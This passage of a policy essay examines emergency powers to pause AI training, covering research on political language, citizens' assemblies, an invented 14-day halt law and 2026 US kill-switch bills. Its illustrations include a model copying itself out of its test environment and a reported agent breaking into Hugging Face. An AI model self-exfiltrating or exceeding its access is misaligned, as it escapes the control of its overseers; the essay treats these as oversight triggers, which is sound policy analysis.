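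Kivimäki compared the language of American presidents from 1993 to 2014 with deaths in conflicts where the United States fought. He measured an operation's success by how far average monthly deaths fell below the average of the three years before it. Months in which presidents used the word "peace" more often tended to fall within more successful operations (a correlation of 0.38), and months with more use of "security" within less successful ones (−0.45). The ratio of "peace" to "security" correlated with success at 0.49, which accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation.

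The result is much weaker than 252 months of data would suggest. Every month of an operation gets the same score, so the data contain only as many separate results as there were operations, and a month in which killing doubled can count as a success if the later months were quiet. Presidents also spoke more about security after September 2001, when the wars became harder. Kivimäki found that talk of forcing others to change followed violence more than it preceded it, and he says that his correlations do not prove cause.

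He also limits the idea to violence between people, because nobody can make peace with a virus or the climate. It could suit an arms race in nuclear weapons or AI, in which each government's fear drives the other's behaviour, but it would be little help against a laboratory accident.

### What citizens' assemblies have decided

Another way to avoid the emergency frame is to let citizens consider an extreme risk before a crisis. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen residents, who hear experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations.

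South Korea used a similar process for nuclear power in 2017. The new president, Moon Jae-in, had promised to scrap two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. His government stopped construction for three months while citizens studied the question. In the first survey, 36.6 per cent wanted to finish the reactors and about as many were undecided. After a month of study and a final three-day meeting, 59.5 per cent of the 471 participants wanted to finish them, though most also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Moon accepted the result, although it went against his promise.

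Elsewhere, assemblies have proposed strong climate measures but had less influence. In Ireland in 2017, 80 per cent of an assembly's members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon. The government later adopted a climate law and a rising carbon tax. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three and ministers weakened others. In 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

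The Korean case suggests that deliberation does not necessarily turn fear into support for a ban. It also shows how much opinion can change once people have studied a subject, so polls on AI should be read with caution. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) cite a poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should be paused. An assembly that had studied the question might reach the same view or a different one.

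Organisers can bias a citizens' assembly through their choice of experts, and its members are not accountable to voters. An assembly also takes months, so it cannot decide how to respond to an immediate alarm. But it could help a legislature decide in advance which results should trigger an alarm and how much risk the public will accept.

### An illustration: stopping an AI training run for 14 days

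The following law is invented. It shows how the separate controls could work together, and where they would still fail.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Training runs whose computing costs more than $100 million |
| Trigger | The model fails a danger test that regulators published in advance, for example by copying itself out of its test environment without permission |
| Evidence | A signed statement gives the test result, the estimated range of likelihood and any dissent; an independent evaluator confirms the result |
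| Who decides | The commerce minister signs the order, which lapses after 48 hours unless a judge confirms it |
| Disclosure | The ministry publishes the order and its grounds within a day; the company's security-cleared lawyers and an opposition-led committee see all the evidence |
| Review | A court holds a full hearing by day 7, and the government has to prove its case |
| Renewal | A majority of the legislature can add 14 days, and 60 per cent can add a last 14 |
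| Compensation | The government pays the direct costs unless the company broke the law or hid the danger |
| Expiry | Each order ends on day 14 unless renewed, and the law itself ends after three years |

The company would save a copy of the unfinished model and could resume training from it later. Officials could not use any other law to stop a training run on the same grounds, so they could not avoid the conditions in the way the British and South African governments did.

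A 14-day limit has a precedent in American federal courts, where a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. A private party that asks for an order normally has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order was wrong. The federal government is exempt from this requirement, which is one reason to write compensation into the law.

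**A true alarm.** A model copies part of itself to an outside computer during a published test. The minister signs the order that evening and a judge confirms it the next day. By day 10 evaluators have repeated the result and the company has found no fix, so the legislature adds 14 days. The law has allowed time to change the training method. It would not help if a complete copy had already escaped, or stop a foreign developer from making the same mistake. After 42 days the legislature would have to pass an ordinary law or let the training run continue.

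In a false alarm, engineers discover on day 5 that someone set up the test environment wrongly and gave the model the permission it seemed to have stolen. The judge ends the order at the hearing on day 7. If idle computers and staff cost $2 million a day, the government owes $14 million. It would owe this even if it still insisted that the danger was real. If officials had to pay only for mistakes they admitted, they would have a reason not to admit them.

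How many false alarms would be worth tolerating? A full 14-day halt would cost $28 million. Suppose that, when the alarm is true, the halt removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so that it is worth $1 billion. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true. The halt is worthwhile if:

p × $1 billion > $28 million, so p > 2.8 per cent

The halt would be justified if about one alarm in 36 were true. If the company also lost $200 million because its rivals moved ahead, the required share of true alarms would rise to 22.8 per cent, or nearly one in four. Because the halt is short and reversible, it can be reasonable on evidence that would not justify a permanent ban.

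A president might want to punish a company whose head supports the opposition. The minister could not stop the company's model just by calling it a threat to national security, because the order requires a failed test and independent confirmation. If officials invented a result, the company's lawyers and the committee could compare it with the test records. The president could still harm the company by timing a 48-hour stop for the eve of a share sale, or by ordering tests of it far more often than of other companies. Officials could also threaten a halt in private until the company gave in, leaving nothing for a judge to review. The law could reduce this danger by requiring officials to tell the committee whenever they request a voluntary pause, but they might not comply, and a frightened company might not report them.

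### The bills before Congress

Several American proposals from 2026 would create similar powers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month, and it is closer to the invented law, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* summarises a draft that Anthropic circulated.

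| Proposal | Who orders the stop | Condition | What the order can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented law | A minister, then a judge within 48 hours | A failed test that regulators published in advance | A training run |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The system can cause catastrophic harm | Powerful systems that companies offer to others |
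| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A company's AI development |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | The release or use of a model |

The Kill Switch Act sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but its scope is narrow. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That agent used an unreleased model and began inside a test,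 so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill would not cover an ordinary training run either.

The FRONTIER Act does cover development, but much would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. Governments have already stretched that word in dealing with terrorism, and a commerce secretary could do the same with an AI model. A list of published tests would make that harder, although it would miss dangers nobody had thought to test for.

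Anthropic's draft protects companies best against political abuse, because no official could stop a model without a judge. It would also bar every other department from suspending a model, which would probably have prevented the export-control order against Fable 5 in June. The company stands to benefit from such a rule and chose the thresholds, but the limit of 50 people is low for a law about catastrophe. Proving that the threat is imminent may be harder than meeting that limit when the only evidence so far is a test result.

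None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence even if nobody knows what evidence is enough to order one or whether the procedure works. Officials and companies could find out by rehearsing a shutdown with a judge and the oversight committee before they need one.
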